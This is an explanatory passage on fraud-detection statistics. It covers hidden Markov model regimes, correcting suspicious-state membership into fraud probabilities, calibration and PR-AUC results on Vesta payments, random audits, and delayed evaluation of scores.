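*Posterior Regimes and Latent Deception* (Obukofe, O'Hare and Dike, 2026) treats the recorded labels as correct and studies a different gap. It uses 590,540 online payments from Vesta, 20,663 of them labelled as fraud. The balanced dataset in the 2021 dropout experiment had exactly twice as many payments as this dataset has frauds, so it probably contained the same frauds.

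Their hidden Markov model assumes that a customer moves between a small number of unobserved states, each of which tends to produce a certain kind of payment. After each payment, the program updates the probability of every state:

1. Use the transition probabilities to predict the customer's next state.
2. Multiply each state's probability by how likely that state is to produce the observed payment.
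3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a customer has a 5% chance of being in the suspicious state. If the chance of staying there is 36% and the chance of entering it from another state is 3%, the customer has a 4.7% chance of being in it at the next payment, before that payment is observed. If the payment is 20 times as likely under the suspicious state as under the others, the chance rises to 49%.

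The Bayesian versions of the hidden Markov model put distributions over the transition probabilities and over the mean and variance of each state's payments. This matters most for rare states, which have little data. The prior favours staying in the same state, and a fast approximation replaces exact sampling. In the most accurate version, a neural network first learns from the fraud labels to compress 741 features into 64 numbers, and the hidden Markov model then takes those numbers as input.

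The suspicious state is simply the one with the highest recorded fraud rate. In the chosen model, which had nine states, that rate was 50.9%. A payment that certainly belongs to the state therefore has only about an even chance of being fraudulent. Obukofe and colleagues correct the score by weighting every state's fraud rate by its probability:

fraud probability = Σ (probability of state k) × (fraud rate in state k)

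If a payment has a 90% chance of belonging to the suspicious state, that state contributes 0.90 × 0.509 = 0.458 to the payment's fraud probability. The other states have an average fraud rate of about 1.7%, so the total is roughly 46%. Under the costs assumed earlier, a bank that mistook the 90% for the fraud probability would block the payment, although a review would be cheaper.

### Measuring and correcting the gap

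Obukofe and colleagues measure the problem with the mean regime interpretation error (MRIE), the average probability of the suspicious state multiplied by the share of that state's payments that are genuine. Here it is 0.038 × 0.491, or about 1.9 percentage points. They point out that the MRIE is not a calibration error, because it ignores fraud in the other states. Membership overstates the risk of payments in the suspicious state and understates it elsewhere. Comparing averages would hide this, because the average probability of the suspicious state, 3.8%, happens to be close to the overall fraud rate of 3.5%.

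The correction lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.049 to 0.0001, but this drop is less impressive than it looks. If the state fraud rates were calculated from the same payments used in the test, the average corrected score automatically equals the recorded fraud rate. Nearly all the scores also fell into one or two bins, and even a constant score can have an ECE of zero.

The correction hardly changed the ranking. PR-AUC was 0.199 before and 0.192 after, or 0.193 when the program used only information available at the time of each payment. XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, reached 0.514, though with different features and a slightly different test set. About 42% of frauds fell outside the suspicious state. Distributions over the parameters did not help by themselves either. Without the neural network, PR-AUC was 0.067 for the Bayesian version and 0.078 with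 point estimates, although the two versions had different numbers of states.

The fraud probability implied by membership in the suspicious state also depends on the number of states. With eight states instead of nine, the suspicious state's fraud rate was 22.8%, so a 90% chance of belonging to it would imply a fraud probability of about 21% instead of 46%.

This model can separate payments into groups with different recorded fraud rates, but it cannot identify frauds missing from the records. If 30% of the frauds in the suspicious state had no label, its true fraud rate would be 73% rather than the recorded 51%. The correction formula also uses a single fraud rate for each state, so the distributions over the other parameters don't reflect uncertainty about that rate. The training and test payments came from overlapping periods, so the test doesn't show how the corrected scores would perform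 on later payments.

### Reviewing a random sample

Random reviews, used earlier to improve a classifier, also provide labels that don't depend on its scores or on customers' complaints. In the example of 1,000 payments, suppose the bank investigates 200 of the 930 unlabelled ones at random and finds six frauds. That implies about 28 hidden frauds and an η of 28%. The 95% interval for η is wide, from about 13% to 46%, but it is based on the reviews instead of a prior.

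The rarer the fraud, the more payments a bank must review to estimate its rate. If n random reviews find no fraud, the 95% upper limit on the fraud rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so about 150 reviews can rule out a rate above 2%. Ruling out a rate above 0.015%, the European average for card payments, takes about 20,000 reviews. That would cost €100,000 at €5 a review and take a team checking 100 payments a day more than six months. A bank can reduce the work by sampling high-scoring payments more heavily, provided it weights each result by one over the payment's chance of selection. If it samples low-scoring payments at a rate of 1 in 1,000, each fraud found among them counts as 1,000 frauds, so estimates for low scores remain unstable.

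Deng used random audits to test the procedure for authorising automation mentioned earlier. On Vesta's online payments, with labels arriving after three days, people had to review 27% of payments in total when 5% were audited. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23%, because the better evidence allowed more automation. At 30%, the audits added so many reviews that the total rose to 38%.

Old audits are weaker evidence of the current fraud rate, so the procedure adds an allowance for how much the rate could have changed since. On one day it used 6,643 audits, which were 15 days old on average and had found 85 frauds. The upper limit on the fraud rate was 1.91%, just under the permitted 2%. If the rate could have risen by 0.01 percentage points a day, the limit would have been 2.06% and the bank could not have automated the decision. The actual rate that day was 1.48%. The right allowance can't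 be determined from the audits, so the bank has to choose it beforehand and justify it.

These audits were simulated and never made mistakes. The three retail analysts discussed earlier caught only about half of the frauds they reviewed, and random reviews of that quality would miss about half of the hidden fraud they examined. With random checks, a bank also examines honest customers' purchases without grounds for suspicion. It can limit the intrusion by checking its own records first, phoning customers only when necessary and letting payments proceed in the meantime.

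### Letting some blocked payments through

A bank could check whether the payments it blocks are fraudulent by approving a small random share of them. Suppose it lets through 100 payments of €76 that all have a score of 0.90. If the scores are right, it loses €6,840 to 90 frauds and saves €200 by not blocking ten honest customers. If only 40 are fraudulent, it loses €3,040 and saves €1,200. The test therefore costs least when the scores most overstate the risk of fraud, which is also when the bank most needs the results.

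The ethical problem is that the bank would knowingly allow probable thefts. Cardholders often bear part of the loss, so the bank would have to guarantee immediate refunds. Even then, the money would go to criminals, and a refund doesn't undo a victim's distress. The bank should exclude known stolen cards, customers at particular risk and any payment the law requires it to stop. It could also set a low limit on the amount, but the results would then apply only to small payments of the kinds it hasn't excluded.

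A less harmful test is to hold a random sample of blocked payments and ask the cardholders about them before any money moves. This works well for stolen cards but less well for scams, because a deceived customer may insist that the payment is genuine.

### Waiting before judging the scores

In delayed evaluation, the bank treats recent payments as unlabelled and waits until most fraud reports have arrived before comparing scores with outcomes. This costs little and requires no experiment that puts customers at extra risk. However, the bank may keep using a classifier that no longer works while it waits, and fraudsters may have changed their methods by the time the results are in.

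A bank can get an earlier estimate from the usual pattern of reporting delays. If 30% of known frauds are normally reported within a day, 30 reports after one day suggest an eventual total of 100. But if a new kind of fraud is harder to notice and only 20% is reported that quickly, 100 frauds produce 20 reports and the estimate is 67. Fraud would appear to have fallen by a third when it had only become slower to detect. The bank could detect the change by comparing each week's early estimate with its later count, but only after the later reports arrive.

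Waiting also does not reveal frauds that nobody reports. In the example of 1,000 payments, the count would stop at 70 however long the bank waited.
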